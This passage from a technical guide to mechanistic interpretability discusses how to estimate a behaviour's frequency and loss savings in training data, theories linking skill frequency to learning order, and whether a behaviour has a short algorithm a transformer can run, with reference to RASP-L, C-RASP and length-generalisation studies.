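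Counting the brackets that don't hold an acronym, as in "Big Government Agency (founded in 1950)", is also useful. If only one in five brackets after a name like this holds an acronym, a model that always writes one will be wrong four times out of five. The target behaviour then includes detecting when the rule applies, which may require a more complex mechanism than the rule itself.

Ideally, the researcher searches the text that the model was trained on, which is public for open models such as OLMo and Pythia. OpenAI never released WebText, the 40 gigabytes of web pages that GPT-2 was trained on, so Redwood's call for heuristics pointed readers to an open imitation called OpenWebText. A substitute should leave out whatever the original left out. WebText contained no Wikipedia pages, which are full of names followed by acronyms in brackets, so a corpus with a lot of Wikipedia would probably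 overstate how many acronyms GPT-2 saw.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Searching terabytes of text for a pattern takes a long time, but ready-made indexes exist for fixed phrases. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one based on a suffix array, which lists every position in a corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and a program can count them by finding only the first and the last. The indexes cover 5 trillion tokens in total, and a count over RedPajama, an open corpus of about 1.4 trillion tokens, takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The public interface, documented on infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, can also return the distribution of tokens that follow a phrase. An update listed in infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024) lets users limit how far apart the terms of a combined search may be, for example to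 find "gave" shortly before "to".

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed index that is 44% of the size of the text, whereas a suffix array is several times larger than the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile (Pythia's training corpus) and three web crawls from early 2025. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds. The index works on raw characters, so it doesn't depend on how a particular model splits words into tokens.

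Both systems match exact strings, so they can't search for a pattern such as "any two capitalised words". A researcher can instead search for a fixed fragment such as "Agency (" or "Association (", retrieve a sample of the documents that contain it, and run the full pattern on those. When a model's training text isn't public, a researcher can compare counts from two or three other corpora to see how much the result depends on which one is used as a substitute.

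### When no pattern captures the behaviour

IOI has no such fragment, so the researcher has to read samples and label them by hand. A random sample of ordinary text would contain too few examples of anything rare, so it makes sense to filter the text with a loose pattern first and label only the passages that match.

In an invented example, a filter for verbs of giving followed by "to" and a name matches 300 times per million tokens. The researcher labels 400 of the matches and finds 24 in which the recipient is one of two people already mentioned. That is 6% of the matches, or 18 cases per million tokens. The standard error of the proportion is $\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94/400} \approx 0.012$, so a 95% interval is about 11 to 25 cases per million tokens. Finding 24 cases without the filter would have meant reading about 1.3 million tokens.

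The number of cases the filter misses is harder to estimate. If the researcher reads 10,000 tokens of unfiltered text and finds no further cases, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as 300 per million tokens, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of that size. Widening the filter, for example to every sentence that repeats one of two names, is a better use of the time than reading more unfiltered text. A current language model could label far more examples than a person, though somebody would still need to check some of its labels.

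Variengien suggests finding candidate behaviours by playing the next-token prediction game, in which a person repeatedly guesses the next token of real text. Features that are common in training also come up often in the game, and the player notices which guesses needed a rule.

### Loss saved per occurrence

The saving at each occurrence is the average of

$$\log_2 \frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}},$$

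where the two probabilities are those that a model gives the right token with and without the behaviour. The second has to come from some comparison, such as a smaller model that can't do the task, or the distribution of tokens that follow the last few words in a large index.

The estimate depends heavily on what the model is assumed to do without the behaviour. GPT-2 small gave the right name in IOI sentences a mean probability of 49%, and the odds of about 35 to 1 leave roughly 1.4% for the other name. A model that predicted one of the two names just as strongly, but couldn't choose between them, would give each about 25%. Choosing the right name therefore reduces the loss by just under one bit, and one bit is the most that a choice between two equally likely options can save. The saving in natural text must be smaller, since real recipients don't always follow the rule. A model that didn't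 predict a name from the text at all might give "Mary" a probability of 0.1%, and going from there to 25% reduces the loss by about eight bits. By this estimate, most of the value comes from copying a recent name at all, which is useful in many sentences besides those about giving, and choosing the right name, which made the IOI circuit famous, adds comparatively little.

Multiplying the two estimates can reverse a ranking by frequency. These figures are again invented:

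| Target feature | Occurrences per million tokens | Loss without, in bits | Loss with, in bits | Importance, in bits per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending of a common word that the tokeniser splits | 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 100 |
| Acronym after a full name | 40 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 320 |

The acronym is 125 times rarer than the word ending but matters about three times as much overall. A model still wouldn't necessarily allocate capacity to it first. If the acronym algorithm needs ten times as much capacity, the word ending reduces the loss more per unit of capacity.

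Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured how the loss of Pythia models is spread over about 10 million tokens of the Pile. Tokens with a loss near zero were by far the most common, but tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits dominated the average. This supports the idea that frequency alone is a poor guide, but a researcher needs to know how much loss a behaviour has removed, and these figures measure the loss that remains. Some of the high-loss tokens are unpredictable. The tokens worth studying are those with a low loss because the model has already learned an excellent algorithm for them, which may be true of some of the low-loss tokens here.

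### Behaviours with nothing to count

Some behaviours, like the ampersand loop of text-ada-001, probably imitate no target feature. Variengien advises suspecting this whenever nobody can convincingly explain why a behaviour would lower the loss.

The researcher has to count at several levels of generality, because a count of zero for an exact string doesn't show that the behaviour matters little in training. Almost any twenty-word sentence has a count of zero in an index of the training data, including sentences that the model handles with mechanisms it used often in training. For example, the exact string "This&is&a&sentence&" is probably missing, but words joined by ampersands may occur in web addresses. Text that repeats an earlier part of the same document is common enough that Michaud and colleagues had to filter it out before they could sort a model's other predictions into groups.

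A simple experiment can then show whether the model responds to these particular symbols and words or to repetition in general. If the loop continues when percent signs replace the ampersands and nonsense replaces the words, the model is responding to repetition in general. In that case, the frequency of repetition in the training data explains why the mechanism exists, and natural repeated text is a better place to study it.

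### Skills ranked by use

Michaud and colleagues also developed a theory of how frequency determines what a model learns. They assume that knowledge comes in discrete chunks, or quanta, each of which is a fact, an algorithm or some other skill, and that a model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't. A well-trained model learns the quanta in order of how much they reduce the loss, starting with the largest reduction. If every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount each time it is used, the model learns the most frequently used quanta first.

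Their last assumption is that the frequencies follow a power law. The $k$-th most used quantum helps to predict a randomly chosen token with probability

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a token costs $b$ on average before the model has learned the quantum it depends on, and $a$ afterwards. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has the loss

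$$L_n = \sum_{k \le n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k>n} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k.$$

For large $n$, an integral approximates the remaining sum, since $\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. This gives

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

So the total loss falls smoothly as a power of $n$, even though the model learns each skill all at once. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size, so the excess loss falls as the same power of model size.

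The theory turns into a rule about counts once it includes a threshold for learning. As an example, Michaud and colleagues suppose that a network needs $\tau$ examples that use a quantum before it can learn it. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $D p_k$ uses of the $k$-th quantum, so the last one learned satisfies $D p_n = \tau$, and

$$n \propto (D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, learning ten times as many skills takes $10^{1.4} \approx 25$ times as much data and divides the excess loss by $10^{0.4} \approx 2.5$.

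If $\tau$ were known for language models, a researcher could discard any target feature that occurs fewer than $\tau$ times. But $\tau$ is unlikely to be a single number, because the biography experiments described earlier suggest that it depends on what else competes for the model's capacity.

The assumption that all skills reduce the loss by the same amount per use also needs relaxing. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on a token is $-\log p_k$ before the model learns the relevant quantum, the same as for a model that knows only the overall frequencies. Rare skills then reduce the loss more per use, but not by much. Going from one use in 1,000 tokens to one in 10,000 raises the reduction from 10 bits to 13.3, so the rarer skill is still 7.5 times less important. The resulting loss curve is close to the original power law. Under this assumption, a skill is never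 more important than a more common one just because it is rarer, unless the more common skill applies to more than a third of all tokens. In the table above, the acronym matters more because the word ending was already easy to predict.

### A test with known frequencies

Nobody can list the skills behind ordinary text, so Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task called multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is 1, and its position selects one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether three particular bits among the other 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. It must learn from examples which three bits matter. The $i$-th subtask appeared with probability proportional to $i^{-1.4}$, so $\alpha$ was 0.4 and the most common subtask was about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

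They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and separately varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order of subtask frequency, and together they produced a smooth power law in the average loss. Larger networks and larger training sets led to more of the rare subtasks being learned. The pattern was noisier for network size, possibly because the random starting values influence which subtasks a small network learns.

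This shows that the mechanism can work in a setting built to suit it. All 500 subtasks are equally difficult and learning one doesn't help with any other, so only frequency could determine the order in which they are learned. Even here, the theory's assumption that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency didn't quite hold. The measured time varied as $p_k^{-0.81}$, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn.

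The evidence from language models is much weaker. Predicting most tokens seems to benefit from several skills at once, whereas the theory assumes one quantum per token. When Michaud and colleagues grouped a small Pythia model's predictions into approximate skills, the group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08. The difference is within their stated uncertainty of at least 0.2, but an uncertainty that large makes this a weak test.

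### Frequency and the structure inside a model

A researcher who wants a readable mechanism needs to know whether frequent features also have simpler internal structure. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined this for facts such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. For some relations, one linear formula, $Ws + b$, approximates how the model turns its internal vector $s$ for the subject ("Miles Davis") into its vector for the answer ("trumpet"), with the same $W$ and $b$ for every musician. To test a formula, they used it to edit the subject's vector and measured how often the model switched to the intended new answer, such as "guitar".

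They then counted how often the subject and the answer appeared in the same stretch of training text. For the OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms, which took 900 processors about a day. The counts correlated strongly with the success of the edits ($r = 0.82$). Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether a model reached its count early or late in training.

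There were exceptions. When given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the two had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The linear formula succeeded in only 44% of edits for this relation. So the model had learned a rare relation well enough to answer but without the simple structure, as expected if accuracy can come from a less simple mechanism. The study covers three models and one kind of structure, and it didn't vary the frequencies experimentally, so frequent relations might be simpler for some other reason.

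Researchers can use the correlation to estimate how often terms occur in a model's training text when the model's weights are public but the text isn't. A predictor fitted to OLMo estimated term frequencies in GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's confidence and accuracy. Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, but the predictor gave 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

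### Skills that wait their turn

How often a skill is needed in training affects when a model learns it, but the relationship depends on how training works. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rarer task. It made little progress on that task until it had mastered the common one, and then it improved quickly. The researchers named this the Domino effect.

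They attribute this to the optimiser, the procedure that uses gradients to change the parameters. A gradient gives the direction and strength in which each parameter should change to lower the loss. With plain gradient descent, a skill that comes up a tenth as often contributes a tenth as much to each change, so it takes about ten times as long to learn. Adam, the optimiser they used, divides each parameter's change by the recent size of its gradient. In the extreme case, every parameter moves by a fixed amount and only the sign of its gradient matters. While the network is learning the common skill, that skill determines almost all the signs. Once the network has learned it, its gradient vanishes and the rare skill gets full-sized steps.

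Liu and colleagues summarise this as a competition for a shared resource. If $u_i$ is the part of skill $i$ that the network has yet to learn, then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0},$$

where $\eta$ sets the overall speed and $N_0$ stands for wasted effort. Dividing the equations for two skills by each other gives $u_2 = u_1^{\,p_2/p_1}$. For a skill ten times rarer than another, $0.01^{0.1} \approx 0.63$, so 63% of it remains to be learned when only 1% of the common one does.

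If the frequencies are very far apart and no effort is wasted, this reduces to the Domino model, in which the network learns skills one after another and each takes the same time. The network then takes 100 times as long to finish learning the hundredth skill as it took to finish the first. If the time to learn a skill were instead inversely proportional to its frequency, with $\alpha = 0.4$ as before, the hundredth would take $100^{1.4} \approx 630$ times as long as the first. In experiments on multitask sparse parity, the best Adam settings gave results between the two predictions.

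The exact count is therefore less important for choosing a behaviour. When the model learns a skill depends largely on how many skills come before it, and a rare feature may be closer to being learned than its frequency suggests, if the model has capacity left for it.

### Skills that build on other skills

The same study shows that when a network learns a task depends heavily on what it has already learned. A network was trained on three equally frequent tasks: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. It began to improve on the third task just after it had mastered the first two. When the third task was the parity of four other bits, the network learned it much later. Both versions of the third task were equally frequent and, when learned alone, equally difficult, but in the first version the network had already learned the two parities that together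 determine the answer.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, put this into a formula. If the network has already acquired a set of skills $I$, the time it needs for a new skill $q$ is

$$T_q(I) \propto \frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}.$$

Here $p_q$ is the share of examples that require the skill, and $\kappa_q(I)$ is how hard the skill is to acquire given $I$. Their example is a network learning to compute $x^8$, which may be very hard to learn directly, but a network that can already square a number only has to repeat that operation. Sharing parts therefore saves training time as well as capacity.

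On 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty with no shared parts, frequency predicted the order of learning well (rank correlation −0.80 between frequency and time of learning). Minniti and colleagues then built tasks in pairs, where the answer to a "child" task could be computed from the answer to its "parent". When child tasks came up 1.1 times as often as parents, the network learned the parents first, and its losses were consistent with reusing the parents' answers. When the functions were the same but children came up five times as often as parents, the network learned most of the children first, and its losses were consistent with solving them by a direct shortcut.

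This matters more for interpretability than a change in timing does, because it means frequencies can influence which algorithm a network learns. A researcher who expects a behaviour to have two steps should estimate how often the first step is useful by itself. If it rarely is, the model may have learned the behaviour without that step. The result comes from three training runs per condition on artificial data, and Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested their theory on natural language.

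The closest evidence from real language models comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*. They followed four groups of open models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens of training. They tested each model at about 20 points on 91 tasks, 38 of which chained simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. Models reached 80% accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. They learned copying and simple coreference early, then changes of case, then word forms, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation.

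Two of the models, Amber and Crystal, learned from very different mixtures of text, one mainly natural language and the other with a lot of code. The orders in which they learned the tasks still had a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that moderate differences between corpora don't change the order much, which gives some support to counting in a stand-in corpus. But the team didn't count how often each task occurs in training, so the results can't separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty. The orders also agreed much less when the team measured how long a model took to reach a given fraction of its own best score, rather than a fixed level of accuracy.

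The models learned the chained task after both of its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in three. All three involved giving the first letter of a word, which is the step a person would use to make an acronym. A model that learns the longer task before that step may well be doing it some other way.

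## Judging whether a short algorithm exists and is cheap for a transformer

A target feature can matter a great deal in training and still have no short algorithm for predicting it, as with the choice between "is" and "was". Before examining the model's internals, a researcher can sketch the loss-complexity curve by writing down several methods of predicting the feature, from crude to exact, and measuring how well each does on real text.

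### Scoring a program against cheaper rules

The researcher first writes the best short program they can for the behaviour, then lists the rough rules a model could use instead. The usual competitors are to predict the most common answer, to predict whatever tends to follow the last word, to pick the word at a fixed position, and to find the latest earlier match for the current word and copy what came after it. When there are two possible answers, a few lines of Python turn each rule's accuracy into a loss:

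```python
from math import log2

def loss(rule, examples):
    right = sum(rule(text) == answer for text, answer in examples)
    q = (right + 1) / (len(examples) + 2)
    return -(q * log2(q) + (1 - q) * log2(1 - q))
```

This is the loss, in bits, of a model that follows the rule with confidence that matches the rule's accuracy. The added 1 and 2 keep `q` away from zero, where the logarithm is undefined. A rule that is right half the time gives a loss of one bit, and a rule that is right on 990 of 1,000 examples gives a loss of about 0.09 bits. A rule that is almost always wrong also gives a very low loss, because a model could learn to do the opposite.

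In IOI, for example, the most recent name is always the wrong answer, so "name the other person" scores as well as "name the person mentioned once". When Wang and colleagues used sentences that mention Mary a second time, the second rule has no answer, but the first still gives Mary. GPT-2 small usually answered Mary too, though it may use both rules to some extent.

The strongest baseline is a weighted vote of all the simple rules, since a bag of heuristics is roughly that. The researcher can fit the weights on half the examples and score the vote on the other half. If the program still scores far higher, the curve probably has a sharp bend. If each extra rule brings a small gain and the program adds only another small gain, a bag of heuristics is more likely. Nobody has established how big the gap needs to be, so this test is better for ranking candidates than for accepting or rejecting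 one.

### Subject–verb agreement with a distracting noun

After "The keys to the cabinet", the right verb is "are", although the nearest noun is singular. The program looks short:

```python
def verb(text):
    return "are" if is_plural(subject(text)) else "is"
```

But `subject` has to analyse the grammar of the sentence and `is_plural` needs a vocabulary, so the one line hides most of the work.

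Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 natural sentences in which "is" or "are" has a noun as its subject, and gets these invented results:

| Rule | Right out of 1,000 | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always "is" | 650 | 0.93 |
| Repeat the latest "is" or "are" in the text | 700 | 0.88 |
| Agree with the first noun in the sentence | 900 | 0.47 |
| Agree with the latest noun | 940 | 0.33 |
| Agree with the latest noun outside a prepositional phrase | 980 | 0.15 |
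| Agree with the true subject | 990 | 0.09 |

Replacing the rule "always predict 'is'" with "agree with the latest noun" saves 0.60 bits. Ignoring nouns in phrases like "to the cabinet" saves another 0.18, and full grammatical analysis saves only 0.06 more. The bend in the curve is therefore at the latest-noun rule, which is probably not what the researcher hoped to find. The interesting part of the behaviour, ignoring the distractor, comes from a series of smaller improvements.

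A test set made up only of sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" would hide this. The latest-noun rule fails on every one of them, so the grammatical program seems far ahead, but training rewards the average over real text, where such sentences are a small minority. Constructed prompts are still the best way to find out which rule a model follows, as long as the rules disagree on them:

| Prompt | First noun | Latest noun | Latest noun outside a prepositional phrase | True subject |
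|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are | are |
| Behind the cabinets, the key | are | is | is | is |
| The keys that the man lost | are | is | is | are |
| The key that the men lost | is | are | are | is |

Each rule gives a different pattern of answers. A model that matches the last column on many such prompts is doing more than following the simple rules listed here, but it could still use separate mechanisms for prepositional phrases and relative clauses. One reason to expect a shared mechanism is that knowing the subject also helps predict pronouns and later verbs. If the model already identifies the subject for those predictions, it needs little extra machinery for agreement.

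### Short in Python, long in a transformer

A program's length in Python poorly predicts how much capacity it takes in a transformer. An attention head compares the current position with all earlier ones at once, so matching a word and copying something from its position takes the same capacity whether the match is three words back or three hundred. Continuing a repeated sequence takes two heads. The first records at each position which token came before it. The second, called an induction head, is in a later layer. It finds the position whose recorded token matches the current token and copies the token there. Finding the most frequent letter in a string is also easy, because a head that attends equally to every position computes each letter's share of the string.

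Other tasks are trivial in Python but awkward for attention. Python copies a list with `list(s)`, but a transformer has no pointer that moves along the list. An induction head can replace the pointer only while every token is unique. Once "a" has appeared before both "b" and "c", matching on "a" doesn't determine which token comes next. Python can check whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones with `sum(bits) % 2`, but this is one of the hardest simple tasks for a transformer.

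MLP layers are needed when the output depends on a combination of features at one position. For example, "bun" is more likely after "hot dog". An attention head can bring "hot" to the position of "dog", but if the model just added the effect of each word, it would also make "bun" more likely after "hot water" and "guard dog". Raising the probability of "bun" only when both words are present requires a non-linear step.

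A conjunction over many positions, such as checking that 20 bits are all ones, is easy for a transformer because one attention head can detect a zero anywhere. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on this task with data in which the last five bits were always one. They then tested it on strings where any zero was among those five, and it got every answer right. The theory that networks learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data predicts that the model would ignore bits that never vary, but for a transformer it is simpler to treat all positions alike than to leave five out.

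### When a table is cheaper than a procedure

A lookup table over single tokens needs one entry per token, and a table over pairs needs the square of that number, so tables stay small when few distinct inputs matter. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer that learned to count from one number to another and gets each next number from a table. A single matrix maps "12" to "13" and "13" to "14", and attention handles only the start and end of the count. A Python programmer would write `x + 1`, but the table is simple enough for a transformer when the range of numbers is limited.

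Researchers sometimes find both a lookup table and a procedure for the same task. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, they recovered one program that stores combinations of three tokens (there would be 17,576 for a 26-letter alphabet) and another that uses only attention. A researcher who expects the procedure should therefore look for the table too.

Whether a transformer memorises or learns a general procedure also depends on the variety of the data and the length of training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of balls drawn from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mix of colours (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). A model can memorise the urns and work out which one it is seeing, or it can estimate the mix from the balls drawn so far. With few urns the models memorised, and with many they estimated.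 With an intermediate number, they first behaved as if they were estimating, then switched to memorising after more training.

The explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity. In a simplified form, after $n$ examples the preference for the table is

$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{table})}{P(\text{procedure})} = n\,(L_{\text{procedure}} - L_{\text{table}}) - (K_{\text{table}} - K_{\text{procedure}}),$$

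where $L$ is the loss per example and $K$ the complexity, both in bits. If the table saves 0.01 bits per example but needs 10,000 more bits, it wins after a million examples. Adding urns makes the table bigger and also reduces its advantage, so the switch should come disproportionately later, and Wurgaft and colleagues observed this. A natural-language behaviour with a small, closed set of inputs, such as the days of the week, is therefore a likely case for a table, especially in a model with long training.

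### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which algorithms a transformer will learn. They started from RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One operation matches keys against queries and averages the selected values, as an attention head does. Others apply a function at each position, as an MLP layer does. Programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their restricted version, RASP-L (for "learnable"), also limits arithmetic on positions. A program may compare two positions or step to the next one, but not halve a position to find the middle of the input.

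They conjectured that a transformer trained to near-perfect performance on a task will probably also succeed on inputs longer than any in training, under three conditions:

- One transformer can do the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program exists for it.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails elsewhere.

If a model succeeds on inputs longer than those in training (length generalisation), that is good evidence that it has learned a procedure, because a memorised table of short cases would not cover long ones. The third condition resembles the competing-rules test. If "agree with the latest noun" fits nearly all the data, training does little to teach the model any other rule.

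Models generalised well to longer inputs on four tasks that have simple RASP-L programs. A model trained to count sequences of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect at length 100, and a model trained to find the most frequent element in strings of up to 10 tokens had a median accuracy of 50% at length 60. The other two tasks were sorting and copying unique tokens. On parity (the odd-or-even task) and addition, which have no simple RASP-L program, models did no better than chance when inputs were five or more tokens longer than in training. Models also failed to generalise when copying strings made of only two different tokens.

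The more convincing tests changed a task to make its program shorter or longer. In the parity task, every model trained on lengths up to 40 was perfect at length 50 when it wrote out the running parity along with markers for the positions of the ones. In the task of finding the most frequent element, accuracy fell when the model had to write out steps that look natural to a person but have no short RASP-L program. This matters for behaviours with single-token answers, where the model cannot write out intermediate steps. If the researcher's program needs a loop whose state appears nowhere in the text, the model probably does something else.

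The conjecture is about performance, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained weights resemble the program. They point out that one layer may implement several lines of the program, that there is generally no way to find the shortest program, and that RASP-L is poorly suited to numerical methods such as regression. Since RASP-L has no complete formal definition, failing to write a short program for a behaviour is only weak evidence that none exists.

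### C-RASP: proofs and their limits

C-RASP, or counting RASP, has a precise definition, so researchers can prove that a task lies outside it. Each line of a program computes either a count of earlier positions or a true/false value. The IOI rule, for example, needs two lines for each name $n$:

$$C_n(i) = \#[j \le i]\; Q_n(j), \qquad U_n(i) = \big(C_n(i) = 1\big).$$

$Q_n(j)$ is true if position $j$ holds the name $n$, so $U_n(i)$ is true if that name has occurred exactly once by position $i$. C-RASP assumes a fixed vocabulary, so the program has to repeat these lines for every name, which is clumsy. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, whose guarantee can also cover a growing vocabulary.

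In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on every task with a C-RASP program. The program can check whether another token is within a fixed distance and where a position falls in a repeating cycle. The learner sees every input up to half its context length. Among the transformers that fit these inputs perfectly, it picks one whose complexity penalty is close to the minimum. The penalty leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one fails at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure of each wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain.

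They also trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks included eight algorithmic problems and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The models generalised to longer inputs on the 13 languages with programs but not on the other four.

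One of the excluded languages, which is directly relevant to agreement, contains the strings over $a$, $b$ and $e$ in which the last symbol other than $e$ is $b$. If $a$ stands for a singular noun, $b$ for a plural noun and $e$ for any other word, this language tests whether the latest noun is plural. No C-RASP program can apply that test at every distance. A C-RASP program can apply the first-noun rule by checking for a plural noun at the position where the count of nouns reaches one. So the rule that seemed easiest for a person is the harder one for a transformer over long distances. In ordinary prose the latest noun is usually a few words away, and a head that favours nearby nouns would be good enough. But a model that relies on such a head should make more errors as the distance grows, which a researcher can test with padded sentences.

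The size of the program matters as well as its existence. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, considered the task of recognising strings with an even number of $a$'s, up to some limit. With a limit of 100, a C-RASP program can list the cases 0, 2, 4 and so on, which takes 51 clauses. Checking for more than 100 $a$'s takes one comparison with a seven-digit binary number. They proved that the training data needed is at most exponential in program size, so it could grow exponentially with the limit for the first task but only polynomially for the second. This may explain why transformers fail on the even-number task with a limit of 50, although a program exists. But this is an upper bound, so the true requirement could be smaller. The long program is also a table of cases, which a researcher looking for a simple algorithm wants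 to avoid.

No general formula can determine how long the training examples must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm that always finishes can perfectly learn C-RASP programs from a bound on their size, even when the programs have only two levels of nested counting.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) give a procedure that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program (*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*). They tested it on 125 languages by training transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. On languages with a program, the models stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths, while on the others they usually failed soon after those lengths. For each language, the researchers searched for the settings that generalised best and plotted the best successful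 run, so the results show what a transformer can learn, and a typical run may do worse.

The number of layers also limits which algorithms a transformer can run. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that more deeply nested programs can do things that shallower ones can't, and that for one class of transformers nesting depth corresponds to the number of layers. A researcher can therefore count the steps in a proposed program that depend on earlier steps and rule it out if the model has too few layers. All of this applies to the standard architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better generalisation on parity, copying and addition from transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and use more repetitions for harder problems.

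### Do the predictions hold for language models?

The experiments described so far used small models trained on a single task. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on copying and on finding the token next to a given one. The results only partly fit the theory. The models copied strings of up to 50 tokens almost perfectly even when tokens repeated, although no C-RASP program exists for that task. They were poor at finding the neighbour of a token's first occurrence, which a C-RASP program can do. They were also consistently better at returning the token to the right than the token to the left, although the two directions should be equally hard under the theory.

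The limits reappeared when the models copied nonsense Latin paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Their errors almost always began at tokens that had more than one possible successor in the paragraph, where an induction head has no unique match. Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 200. It was perfect on every task with a C-RASP program and worse on every task without one, and the difference between left and right largely disappeared.

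So a C-RASP program indicates that a transformer could learn a procedure, but whether it has depends on the training text. A model predicting ordinary text often needs to continue a sequence to the right but rarely needs to run it backwards. Conversely, a model may do very well at ordinary lengths on a task with no such program, using a method that fails on longer inputs. Varying prompt length is therefore an easy test to run before choosing a behaviour.

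For interpretability, it matters more whether models that generalise contain a readable program. Huang and colleagues decompiled small GPT-2-style transformers into programs in a dialect of RASP, then deleted and simplified lines while checking that the output still matched the model's. They counted a program as successful if it matched on at least 90% of inputs. They extracted programs from the generalising models for all eight algorithmic tasks on which some model generalised, and for nine of 14 formal languages. They had no success with models that didn't generalise. One four-layer model translated into 16,201,616 lines, of which three were enough to find the most frequent character.

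This is the most direct evidence that a short program on paper can correspond to a short program in the weights. The link isn't perfect. The method failed on five of the generalising languages, partly because it has to replace all of the transformer's normalisation steps with linear ones. Nobody has yet applied it to a language model, where a program for one behaviour would share its parts with thousands of others.

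### Measuring complexity

The horizontal axis of the curve needs a measure of complexity. The simplest is compressed program size, which a researcher can find by writing each candidate in Python, including any word lists it needs, and compressing the files. This gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, and it includes the size of any tables. But it also counts a full list of plural nouns towards the complexity of grammatical agreement, even though a language model has to store that list for other reasons, and it makes copying a repetitive string look trivial.

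Program length in RASP-L or C-RASP corrects the second problem, since it reflects what attention does easily. But it can badly understate the size of tables. In the dialect used for decompilation, a single line can contain a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. The researcher should therefore record table size as well as the number of lines and the nesting depth.

The local learning coefficient measures a trained network directly. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameter settings can give the same output. Around a trained solution, consider the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby parameter settings with a loss no more than $\epsilon$ above that of the solution. For small $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors,

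$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. A parameter whose loss rises with the square of its distance from the best value adds $1/2$. If the loss rises with the fourth power, the parameter adds only $1/4$, and if it has no effect, it adds nothing. So $2\lambda$ is an effective parameter count. The same theory gives each solution a cost of roughly

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

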